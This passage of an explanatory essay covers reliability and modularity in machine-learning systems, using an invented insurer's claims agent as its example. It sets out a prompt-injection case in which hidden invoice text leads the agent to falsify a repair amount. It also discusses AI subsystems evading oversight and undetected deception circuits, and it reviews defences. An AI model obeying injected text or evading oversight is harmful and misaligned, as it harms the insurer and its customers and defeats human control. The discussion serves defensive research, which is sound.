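They contrast this with a system that captions photographs. One model lists the objects in the picture, another writes possible sentences about them, and a third picks the best sentence. The system's caption for a photograph of a toy bear placed the bear on a computer that was not in the picture. When researchers corrected the list of objects by hand, the caption got worse. It described a person with glasses holding the bear, though the corrected list contained no person. The sentence-writing model probably added a person because people are more likely than bears to wear glasses.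 Its tendency to add plausible objects was normally useful, because it made up for mistakes in the list.

Ordinary software often has poor specifications too. Kästner and colleagues point out that most are informal or were never written down, and that well-tested features can clash. Call forwarding and call waiting, for example, compete for the same call when a line is busy. They conclude that machine learning worsens an old problem. But programmers can settle a clash like this by deciding which feature should take the call, while nobody can write the corresponding rule for which words make a damage report suspicious.

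Sculley and colleagues call one consequence entanglement and summarise it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose the insurer's fraud model uses the age of a customer's policy, and the insurer adds the number of years she has been a customer as another input. The two numbers carry much of the same information, so retraining will probably shift weight from one to the other and may alter the remaining weights too. Changing the training data or settings can also alter weights throughout the model.

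Entanglement can spread beyond one model. A team that needs a slightly different model can train a small second one to correct the first one's output, which Sculley and colleagues call a correction cascade. The insurer might do this to adapt its car-fraud model to motorcycles, and then correct the motorcycle model for scooters. Each correction is trained on the errors of the model before it, so improving the car model could make the scooter scores worse.

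Other systems may also use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. The insurer's marketing department might find fraud scores in a log and use them to decide who gets a renewal discount. Sculley and colleagues call such users undeclared consumers and recommend access controls to prevent them. Tools can automatically list the dependencies between parts of a conventional program, but tools that do this for data are much rarer.

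### A better fraud score that makes the system worse

Suppose, for example, that 100 of the insurer's 10,000 daily claims are fraudulent, worth €1,000 each on average, and that every claim is below the €2,000 limit. Claims with a fraud score of 0.7 or more still go to a handler, who recognises every fraud she sees.

The old fraud model's scores are too high. It gives 480 claims a day a score of at least 0.7, though only 80 of them are fraudulent. The new model separates fraudulent from honest claims more accurately, and its scores match the actual probability of fraud, so about 70% of the claims scored 0.7 are fraudulent. Because fraud is rare, only 50 claims a day now reach 0.7.

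| | Old model, threshold 0.7 | New model, threshold 0.7 | New model, threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims sent to handlers | 480 | 50 | 480 |
| Frauds stopped | 80 | 40 | 90 |
| Frauds paid | 20 | 60 | 10 |

If the insurer replaces only the model, it pays an extra €40,000 a day to fraudsters. It also makes 430 fewer checks, but at €20 each this saves only €8,600. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 solves the problem, and the handlers then catch more fraud than before for the same work. But the threshold is in the payment program, which belongs to another team and was not faulty. The original threshold was chosen to suit the old model's exaggerated scores, although the interface specified only a number between 0 and 1.

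Adjusting the later parts does not always help. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a self-defeating improvement as one that makes a model better at its own task but makes a later model worse, even after engineers retrain the later one. They divide the later model's avoidable error into three parts:

avoidable error = error from the information it receives + error from being too simple to use that information + error from having too few examples to learn from

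An improvement earlier in the chain can increase any of these. In their main experiment, one model estimated depth from a pair of cameras and passed the result to models that detected cars and pedestrians. A new depth model reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21. Yet the average precision of one car detector fell from 39.91 to 38.75 out of 100, because the new model was better at short range but worse at long range, where most of the cars were. The average precision of one pedestrian detector fell from 34.42 to 27.64. When the researchers trained that detector only on people within 20 metres, the new depth model raised its average precision from 30.53 to 34.20.

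Replacing a language model can cause similar trouble. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined systems in which a language model judges whether documents answer a search query. Changing from version 2.5 to 3.0 of the Qwen model family lost 22.6% of the correct judgements the older version had made. The size of the loss depended on how the prompt was worded. With one prompt, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while going back from 3.1 to 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's. The newer Llama was therefore probably better overall, but it got some cases wrong that the older one had judged correctly.

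### Instructions and data in one channel

Language models have a further problem at their interface, because they receive instructions and data together. A well-written database program sends commands and customer data separately, so if a customer types a command into the name field, the database just stores it as a name. A language model receives the insurer's instructions, the customer's email and the text of the invoice as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

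An invoice could therefore include a line in tiny print telling the agent to record the repair as €1,950, just under the limit for automatic payment. This attack is called prompt injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that a model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. Developers can mark the data, try to detect attacks or train models to prioritise the real instructions, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The NCSC warns that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as fully as they can stop the equivalent attack on databases.

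*ASIDE* (2025) describes an attempt to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and ASIDE mathematically rotates these lists for tokens that belong to data, so the same word is represented differently in an invoice than in an instruction. This gives the network a clearer signal than markers around the text, but the network still has to learn to use it, and the surrounding program has to label the text correctly. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that the NCSC advises developers to design systems that limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

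### Modular and end-to-end driving

Developers of driverless cars have to choose between separate and combined models. In a modular design, one part identifies objects, another predicts how they will move and a third plans the car's path. Kästner and colleagues mention that Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, combined 18 learned models. In an end-to-end design, engineers train one network to turn camera images into driving commands, using errors in the driving to adjust every layer.

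Tesla moved to the end-to-end approach for city streets with version 12 of its driving software. The release notes said that a network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, gave the company's reasons in October 2025. He argued that engineers cannot easily write down human judgements, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or briefly use an empty oncoming lane. He also said that the interface between perception and planning is ill-defined. For instance, a perception module may report birds on the road but leave out the small movements that show whether they are about to cross.

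Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a mixture of the two designs in December 2025. Its engineers can train the parts together, and the parts exchange learned numerical representations that carry more detail than a list of objects. But the system also produces explicit objects and road features, and a separate layer in the car checks the path that the model proposes. Waymo says it keeps these explicit outputs partly for validation. Tesla can also have its network produce readable intermediate results for debugging, so the two companies' designs differ less than the labels suggest. But such a network may still not contain parts that engineers can study separately.

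The experiment by Wu and colleagues supports part of Tesla's argument. They trained their depth model separately, so it had no way to learn that errors on distant cars mattered most. Training the models together could have taught it this, but Wu and colleagues note that doing so is often impractical when outside companies supply some of the models, and that the tasks that use a shared model's output may require conflicting changes to it.

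There is no equally clear evidence about which design is safer on the road. Tesla and Waymo use different sensors and maps and have driven under different conditions, so comparing their accident rates would not isolate the effect of the architecture. An end-to-end design removes the interfaces between modules, where information gets lost but where engineers can also check intermediate results against the facts.

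### Building AI from narrow parts

Engineers can restrict what a trained model receives and what it can do, even if they cannot specify the model itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of experts, supports building systems from narrow parts. Subsystems that perform small tasks without direct knowledge of one another are less able to recognise their situation and evade oversight, and people can monitor the messages that pass between them. The agenda also cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's principle that a controller generally needs to be at least as complex as the system it controls, so narrowing what a system can do makes it easier to control.

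The insurer could apply this to its claims agent. One model would read documents and return only a date, an amount and a category of damage, with no access to email or the internet. A short program would check that the items on the invoice add up to the total. Another program would send one of a few standard letters, and only to an address already on file. No part could log in to the garage's portal, even if old messages contained passwords. A malicious invoice might still falsify the amount, but the limit would cap the loss at €2,000 per claim. The system would also become less useful, because a person would have to answer if a garage requested the car's registration number and no standard letter supplied it.

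Restricting permissions already has wide support. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task and requiring fresh authorisation for anything more. It describes this as one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement, citing guidance from Singapore, the United States and China. This agreement does not show how well the restrictions work, but there is a sound reason for them, since a program that checks permissions outside the model does not depend on the model's judgement.

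There is less evidence for dividing the intelligent part of a system. The 2025 Consensus acknowledged that researchers had done "limited empirical research" on how controllable different modular systems are. The 2026 edition's monitoring section no longer discusses modular design. Casper and Mindermann still include building systems from smaller verified components as a research direction, but they say such methods are neither common nor practical for the most advanced systems.

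A few experiments have tested parts of the idea. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system that separates the reading of untrusted text from the choice of actions. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a small program. A second model reads emails and documents but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses of it. With provable security, the system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The guarantee covers only what the security rules forbid, so a false total on an invoice can still mislead the model that reads it.

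Splitting work into small, checkable steps can also prevent errors from accumulating. A model that is right 99.9% of the time on each step has almost no chance of completing a million steps correctly, for the same reason that Tempus rarely finishes a watch. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) overcame this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving discs between pegs. The researchers had fresh model calls vote on each move and accepted an answer only when it was far enough ahead. The system made more than a million moves without a mistake. But the puzzle has a known strategy and one right answer at each step, while judging whether a damage report is honest has neither. Voting also multiplies the number of model calls, and it fails if all the calls make the same mistake.

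*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested a way of replacing components safely, using robot-like agents as an example. In each of five runs, the researchers prepared 42 candidate upgrades, 24 of which had planted faults, such as requiring extra permissions or behaving worse than the old version. Without screening, every faulty upgrade went live. Checking four kinds of compatibility stopped most of them, though six borderline cases passed and went on to later stages, including trials alongside the old version. The checks covered the same kinds of fault that the researchers had planted, so they might do worse against unexpected faults. The approach also loses one of the main benefits of modularity, because the team has to test how each new part behaves with the rest of the system.

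Dividing a task can also conceal its purpose. Casper and Mindermann point out that some harmful tasks consist of individually harmless steps. At the insurer, one model might summarise a customer's medical letters, another estimate which customers are likely to give up after a delay, and a third decide whose claims to handle last. Each task would be ordinary, but together they would make sick customers wait longest. A monitor that checked each message separately could miss this, so someone would still have to examine how the whole system affects customers.

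## Whether a trained network has parts that can be understood separately

Engineers decide on a program's modules before they write it, but any modules in a neural network have to form during training, because nobody decides which weights will read dates and which will read amounts. If modules form, and the network is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, researchers could study it one part at a time. They have looked for such parts by examining the pattern of a network's connections and the effects of removing pieces of it.

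### Structural and functional modules

A structural module is a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network. A functional module is a part whose removal damages one ability and leaves the others intact. Neuroscientists look for functional modules by double dissociation, in which damage to one brain region impairs one ability but not another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. For example, damage to one region might impair speech but not face recognition, while damage to another impairs face recognition but not speech.

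A network can have structural modules without functional ones. Suppose the insurer trains two separate networks, each to read both dates and amounts, and averages their answers. No connection joins the two, but deleting either one harms the reading of dates as much as the reading of amounts.

Two signals can also be separable even when no neuron carries only one of them. Suppose one neuron carries the sum of two signals, a + b, and another carries their difference, a − b. Deleting either neuron damages both signals. But half the sum of the two neurons' values is a, and half their difference is b, so a researcher who works with these combinations can remove a without changing b.

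Early studies measured structure. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treated small image classifiers as graphs, with neurons as points and weights as the strength of the links. An algorithm sorted the neurons into four groups, and the researchers scored the result by how much of each group's link weight led out of the group:

n-cut = Σ (link weight leaving the group) / (all link weight attached to the group)

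A low score means well-separated groups. The researchers compared each network with 320 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Every network trained on pictures of clothing scored lower than all its shuffled copies. Two-thirds of those trained on handwritten digits did, but only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The trained networks were still "rather monolithic" in absolute terms. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) confirmed that training typically makes networks more clustered.

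Clustering was a poor guide to function. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), researchers built networks from ready-made modules and varied the number of connections between them. The modules specialised reliably only when those connections were extremely sparse, and a network could have moderately high structural modularity with almost no functional modularity.

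Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found the same gap in a larger image classifier. Removing weights made the remaining ones more modular but did not make the model's decisions simpler. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights and retrained the model to recover accuracy. Modularity, measured relative to shuffled weights, rose from 0.27 to 0.54 with 70% removed and to 1.03 with 90% removed. Zhang then looked for the smallest set of internal nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about one class of image, such as alligators. This set averaged 15% of the nodes in the original model and slightly more in the pruned models.

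There is also evidence that a network's functions can be separable even when its individual neurons don't look specialised. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained networks on 11 simulated laboratory tasks, including pointing away from a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli was stronger. They scored how cleanly they could damage one of these two tasks without damaging the other. In one type of network, deleting whole neurons gave a score of 0.00, but deleting suitable combinations of neurons gave 0.47. A type of network with visibly specialised neurons scored 0.59 to 0.73. They also separated grammar from meaning in language models, but the evidence there is weaker because it rests largely on whether each set of combinations retrieved sentences with similar grammar or similar meaning, rather than on disabling one ability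 and checking that the other survived.

### Superposition

A network can store more features than it has neurons because most features are absent from most inputs. This is called superposition, and when it occurs, recombining the neurons cannot completely separate the features.

Suppose two neurons have to record three features of a claim: hail, a foreign currency and a motorcycle. The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

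hail = (1, 0), currency = (−0.5, 0.87), motorcycle = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers are the activities of the two neurons. If several features are present, their directions add up. The next layer reads a feature back by multiplying each neuron's activity by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the two products and replacing any negative result with zero.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Hail reading | Currency reading | Motorcycle reading |
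|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hail | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Currency | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Motorcycle | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hail and currency | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are correct when only one feature is present. With two, they are half as strong as they should be, and with all three, as in a claim for a foreign hail-damaged motorcycle, they are zero. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of claims, only about one in a hundred of the claims with any feature has more than one, so the network can represent a third feature with only rare interference. If each occurred in half the claims, interference would affect 57% of those with any feature.

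Neither neuron has a single meaning. Neuron 1 responds to all three features, and deleting neuron 2 makes a foreign currency indistinguishable from a motorcycle. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which developed the idea of superposition using small artificial networks, cites polysemantic neurons in real image and language models as evidence that superposition occurs there too. Whether those models also share the neat geometry of the small networks is much less certain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference from other features. The features involved in rare faults may therefore be the hardest to isolate.

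### What the experts in a mixture of experts do

Many current language models are mixture-of-experts models, which have a kind of division built in. Some of their layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The name suggests that one expert might process text about biology and another text about law.

Researchers have disagreed about whether experts divide the work by subject or mainly respond to surface features of the text. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) concludes that experts perform narrow operations, often within one domain. In its examples, early experts tend to join fragments of words, middle ones handle grammar, later ones retrieve knowledge of a subject, and the last ones enforce formatting. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) also reports that experts specialise in fine-grained ways that people can interpret.

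For any given distinction, most experts may still be generalists. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) measured how strongly one model's router favoured each of 128 experts for Hebrew and for English. It classed 18 as Hebrew-specific, 16 as English-specific and 94 as shared. These figures describe where the router sends text, but they don't show whether deleting the 18 Hebrew experts would affect the model's English.

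Dividing a model's layers into experts can even make the model harder to trace. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, explains that when researchers alter the activity in one layer, the routers in later layers may select different experts. Researchers then struggle to tell the direct effect of their change from the effect of the new routing. There are also many possible routes, since a layer that selects 8 of 128 experts can do so in about 1.4 trillion ways.

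### Tracing circuits in a production model

A circuit is a small set of connected internal parts that carries out a particular behaviour. In March 2025 Anthropic published circuits from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model its customers were using at the time. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method, which deals with polysemantic neurons by replacing part of the original model with a more readable substitute.

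Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a replacement model with 30 million features, few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others, discarded the weak links and grouped related features by hand. The replacement never matches the original exactly, so they added "error nodes" to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but their size shows how much the explanation leaves out.

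One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. To check it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The trace also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was reasoning in two steps and using a learned association at the same time.

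Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their traces gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. That estimate is their own impression, and the cases they published are the successful ones.

The original method also treated the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, as fixed, so it could show what information had moved but not why the model had attended to a particular word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the traces to cover this step. Researchers also had to group features by hand, which slowed the work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a language model to do the grouping, and it recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100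 questions about capitals. This reduces the manual work of tracing, though the researchers already knew which step to look for.

### Networks with few connections

Researchers can also train a network to be understandable from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

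The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every other node at its average activity. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

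The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark and another registers which kind it is. A later attention step finds the mark and copies its kind to the end of the text. However, even these parts are not isolated from the network's other work, since the circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network and this task uses only nine of them.

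Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If a dense model cost €1 million to train, a sparse equivalent would cost €100 million to €1 billion. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero also reduces capability. OpenAI found that larger sparse models could improve both capability and simplicity, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

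The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between the two. Editing the sparse model's record of the quotation mark then changed what the dense model wrote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

### How far the methods of 2026 reach

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small but otherwise ordinary language model, with 67 million parameters, into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. About 10,000 of the pieces had any effect, and the model needed on average only 205 of them at each position in a text. When the researchers kept only the pieces that mattered for each input, or also switched on random amounts of the others, the model predicted text only as well as the original had after 8% to 27% of its training.

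With larger models, researchers explain selected behaviours. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that around 200 neurons were enough to explain how Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, makes verbs agree with their subjects. Many researchers had assumed that plain neurons each respond to too many unrelated concepts to be used this way, but the circuits were as small as those made from learned features. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) aims to extract such circuits more efficiently by decomposing a model's weights into sparse parts. Barez and colleagues judge that the more detailed methods remain impractical for the largest models. Training a replacement for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of hours on specialised chips.

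### From explaining a circuit to predicting a model

Arora and colleagues use two standard scores for a circuit. Let m be how strongly the model prefers the right verb to the wrong one, and let m₀ be that preference when every node is fixed at its average:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m₀) / (m of the whole model − m₀)

completeness = (m with only the circuit disabled − m₀) / (m of the whole model − m₀)

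A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness, where lower is better, is 0, because the rest of the network can't do the task without it. The 200 neurons in Llama came close to both scores. But the scores are averages over short sentences built from four templates, so they provide little evidence about long contracts, where a subject may come three lines before its verb.

Researchers can still use a circuit to predict a model's behavior beyond the cases in which they found it. Gao and colleagues worked out how one sparse model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. From this, they predicted that a very long list would lower the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model failed in this way, and so did dense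 models of similar ability.

However, they predicted a weakness in one mechanism, and a model may use a different mechanism when the input changes. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examined sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". In three language models, the circuit that completes these sentences changed systematically with the sentence's structure, whereas earlier work had looked for a single circuit. The variants fell into groups, so researchers might be able to catalogue them, but an explanation of one variant would not have predicted the others.

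Predicting a whole model from its circuits also requires that explanations of separate answers still work when combined. If one set of pieces explains the answer to question A and another explains the answer to question B, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the model still answer both correctly when both sets are active. Without this condition, someone could invent a separate piece for every training example and reproduce every answer without explaining anything. The researchers tested their own pieces by searching for combinations of supposedly irrelevant pieces that would damage the model's predictions when switched off. On a scale where zero means identical to the original model's predictions, the difference was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. They do not know how much robustness of this kind is necessary, and total robustness may be too strict a demand, but the result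 casts doubt on whether their local explanations combine into a reliable account of the whole model.

### The completeness objection

Barez and colleagues' main objection to relying on such partial accounts is that dangerous behaviour may come from a mechanism that nobody has described. Researchers cannot measure how much their simplified account leaves out, because they do not understand the original network well enough to compare the two. Replacement models have a further problem. Two networks can give the same outputs through different internal computations, so the original may have a circuit for deception even if researchers find none in the replacement.

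Zhang's experiment gives some support to the usual reply that engineers repair machines they only partly understand. When Zhang removed 70% of the image classifier's weights without retraining it, performance on some classes fell sharply. Restoring weights inside the circuit for a damaged class recovered most of the lost performance on that class, far more than restoring the same number elsewhere. The circuits covered only part of the model and reproduced its decisions imperfectly, yet they showed where the damage was.

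Editing a model by hand is less convincing so far. Bushnaq and colleagues changed one of their 10,000 pieces so that the model would complete every text emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. Ordinary retraining of a small add-on with 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers had also deliberately picked an easy case. They suggest that manual edits may be more useful when good training examples are scarce.

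Barez and colleagues accept partial understanding combined with behavioural safeguards for many general services, but not for high-stakes uses. One well-tested circuit is enough to show that a fault exists and where to start repairing it, but a claim that no such fault exists depends on all the parts of the network that researchers have not explained. The insurer could therefore use a circuit to find out why its agent reads €1,840 as €184.0, repair the fault and rerun its tests on other invoices, but could not use it to rule out the agent one day logging in with a garage's password.

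## Failures among components that each work

Even if the insurer's engineers could understand and test every part of its claims system, the system could still pay the wrong claims, as it did when the new agent's clearer descriptions lowered the fraud scores. A system accident is a failure caused by the way parts interact, and none of the parts need be broken. Researchers disagree about whether such accidents are inevitable and whether backups prevent them.

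### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of system accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He called these accidents "normal" because some systems will have them sooner or later, even if they are rare, because of how the systems are built.

Perrow sorted systems by their interactive complexity and by how tightly they are coupled. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly changes others, which leaves little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely stops the others. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults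 combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

Managing them also involves a dilemma, described in *Book Review*, a summary of his argument. Operators need freedom to act on their own when interactions are unpredictable, but tight coupling calls for central control because each operator's actions affect everyone else's work.

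The invented insurer's system is interactively complex because the agent's writing style affects the fraud scores in a way nobody planned. How tightly the system is coupled depends on the path a claim takes. A claim that goes to a handler can wait a day with little harm, while one that passes the automatic checks leads directly to a bank transfer. Holding automatic payments overnight would loosen the coupling and give staff time to notice unusual figures from that day, but it would slow service and would not stop the agent from logging in to a garage's portal.

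### Can anyone test the theory?

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) compares Perrow's chart of industries with their safety records. Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and airliners rarely crashed. He placed mining fairly low on the chart, though it has always been dangerous. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred an industry's complexity and coupling partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

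*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* examines two more obstacles to falsifying the theory. A long record without a normal accident does not count against it, since one could still happen. Analysts can also change whether an accident counts as normal by redrawing the system's boundary. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Andrew Hopkins adds that the theory applies to only a very small class of accidents and that its concepts are poorly defined.

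Leveson and colleagues propose classifying particular designs instead of whole industries, and observing each design's interactions and coupling directly. This would preserve a testable part of the theory, the prediction that of two designs with the same hazard, the more complex and tightly coupled one should have more accidents. It would not justify the claim that accidents are inevitable.

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, answered Perrow by pointing to organisations that do hazardous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They attributed the safety of these "high-reliability organisations" to practices such as constant attention to small failures, plentiful backups and respect for the judgement of front-line staff. For example, even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing.

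*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that these examples support Perrow more than they refute him. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The organisations in these examples also had nearly complete technical knowledge of their work, and their methods had barely changed in decades. A company that keeps replacing its AI model has neither that knowledge nor that stability.

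Some of the habits can still transfer. People on the spot can decide to abort a carrier landing because aborting is almost always safe. But at a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The insurer could let any handler halt automatic payments, since a few hours' delay does little damage, but a hospital could not let every employee switch off a system that patients depend on.

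### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures to control interactions among components. In her approach, designers state the constraints the whole system must meet and assign a person or mechanism to enforce each one. An accident happens when the components together violate a constraint that was not being effectively enforced.

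Her clearest example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The craft was supposed to descend on its engines and shut them off when signals from its legs indicated touchdown. Unfolding the legs during the descent also produced brief signals, as expected. According to the investigation that Leveson and colleagues cite, the software interpreted these signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. The legs, the software and the engines all met their specifications, but the designers had not accounted for how the signals from the unfolding legs would affect the software.

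Leveson therefore separates reliability from safety. Chernobyl-type reactors have a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years, so they are reliable by that measure. Conversely, a railway signal that often turns red for no reason is unreliable but safe.

For the insurer, one constraint might be that no update may raise the amount paid to fraudsters. To enforce it, a team would run old claims with known outcomes through the whole chain before each release, and would see the effect of the clearer descriptions. One objection is that somebody has to think of the constraint first. Dulac and colleagues reply that people can limit harm without foreseeing its cause, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats. This works for the insurer's €2,000 limit, but less well for harms that nobody has imagined.

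### Two failures in the stock market

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its 2013 order against the firm:

1. Knight's order router, which broke large customer orders into small ones, still contained an old function called Power Peg that the firm had stopped using in 2003.
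2. In 2005 the firm moved the code that counted how much of an order was already filled. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
3. In 2012 programmers wrote a new function and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers. No second person checked.
5. When trading opened, orders with the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept buying and selling after the customers' orders were complete.
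6. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers, so the flag activated Power Peg there too.

The router made about four million trades from 212 customer orders. One server had the wrong code, so not every component worked, but that mistake did so much damage only because of two earlier decisions that had caused no trouble for years. The SEC also found that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would have caught the problem whatever its cause. Leveson argues for constraints on the whole system for this reason.

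The flash crash of 6 May 2010 arose from the interaction between trading programs rather than a fault in one of them. In a joint report that year, the staffs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission described how a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price of the contracts fell more than 5% in under five minutes.

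An automatic mechanism at the exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, deliberately loosening the coupling, and the price began to recover. The investor's program had followed its instructions throughout, but they were poorly suited to a volatile market. The cause remains disputed. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, over deceptive orders he placed that day, and he pleaded guilty to related offences.

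### Backups that fail together

Perrow argued that adding a backup, the obvious defence against failure, also adds complexity and encourages people to take risks. Dulac and colleagues recount the case of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Amazon's cloud service had a comparable failure on 19 and 20 October 2025. By the company's account, three copies of a program updated the network addresses of its DynamoDB database, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. One copy became unusually slow. A second installed a newer list of addresses and began deleting old lists. The slow copy had earlier checked that its own list was newer than the one in use. By the time it installed that list, this was no longer true, so it replaced the new list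 with an old one. The second copy then deleted that list as obsolete. This left DynamoDB with no addresses in Amazon's Virginia region, and the programs could not repair the damage themselves. Staff restored the addresses in under three hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual servers for about 14 hours. Amazon's account describes ordinary automation, with no trained model.

Backups also depend on independence, meaning that one copy's failure makes another's no more likely. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how much rests on this. Suppose three programs vote and each fails on a given input with probability p. If the failures are independent, at least two fail together with a probability of

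3p² − 2p³

If three programs each fail with probability one in a million, and their failures are independent, a majority vote among them fails with probability of about three in a trillion. If all three always fail on the same inputs, the vote is no better than one program. Experiments can refute independence for programs that fail fairly often, but nobody can test extremely reliable programs long enough to confirm that their failures are independent.

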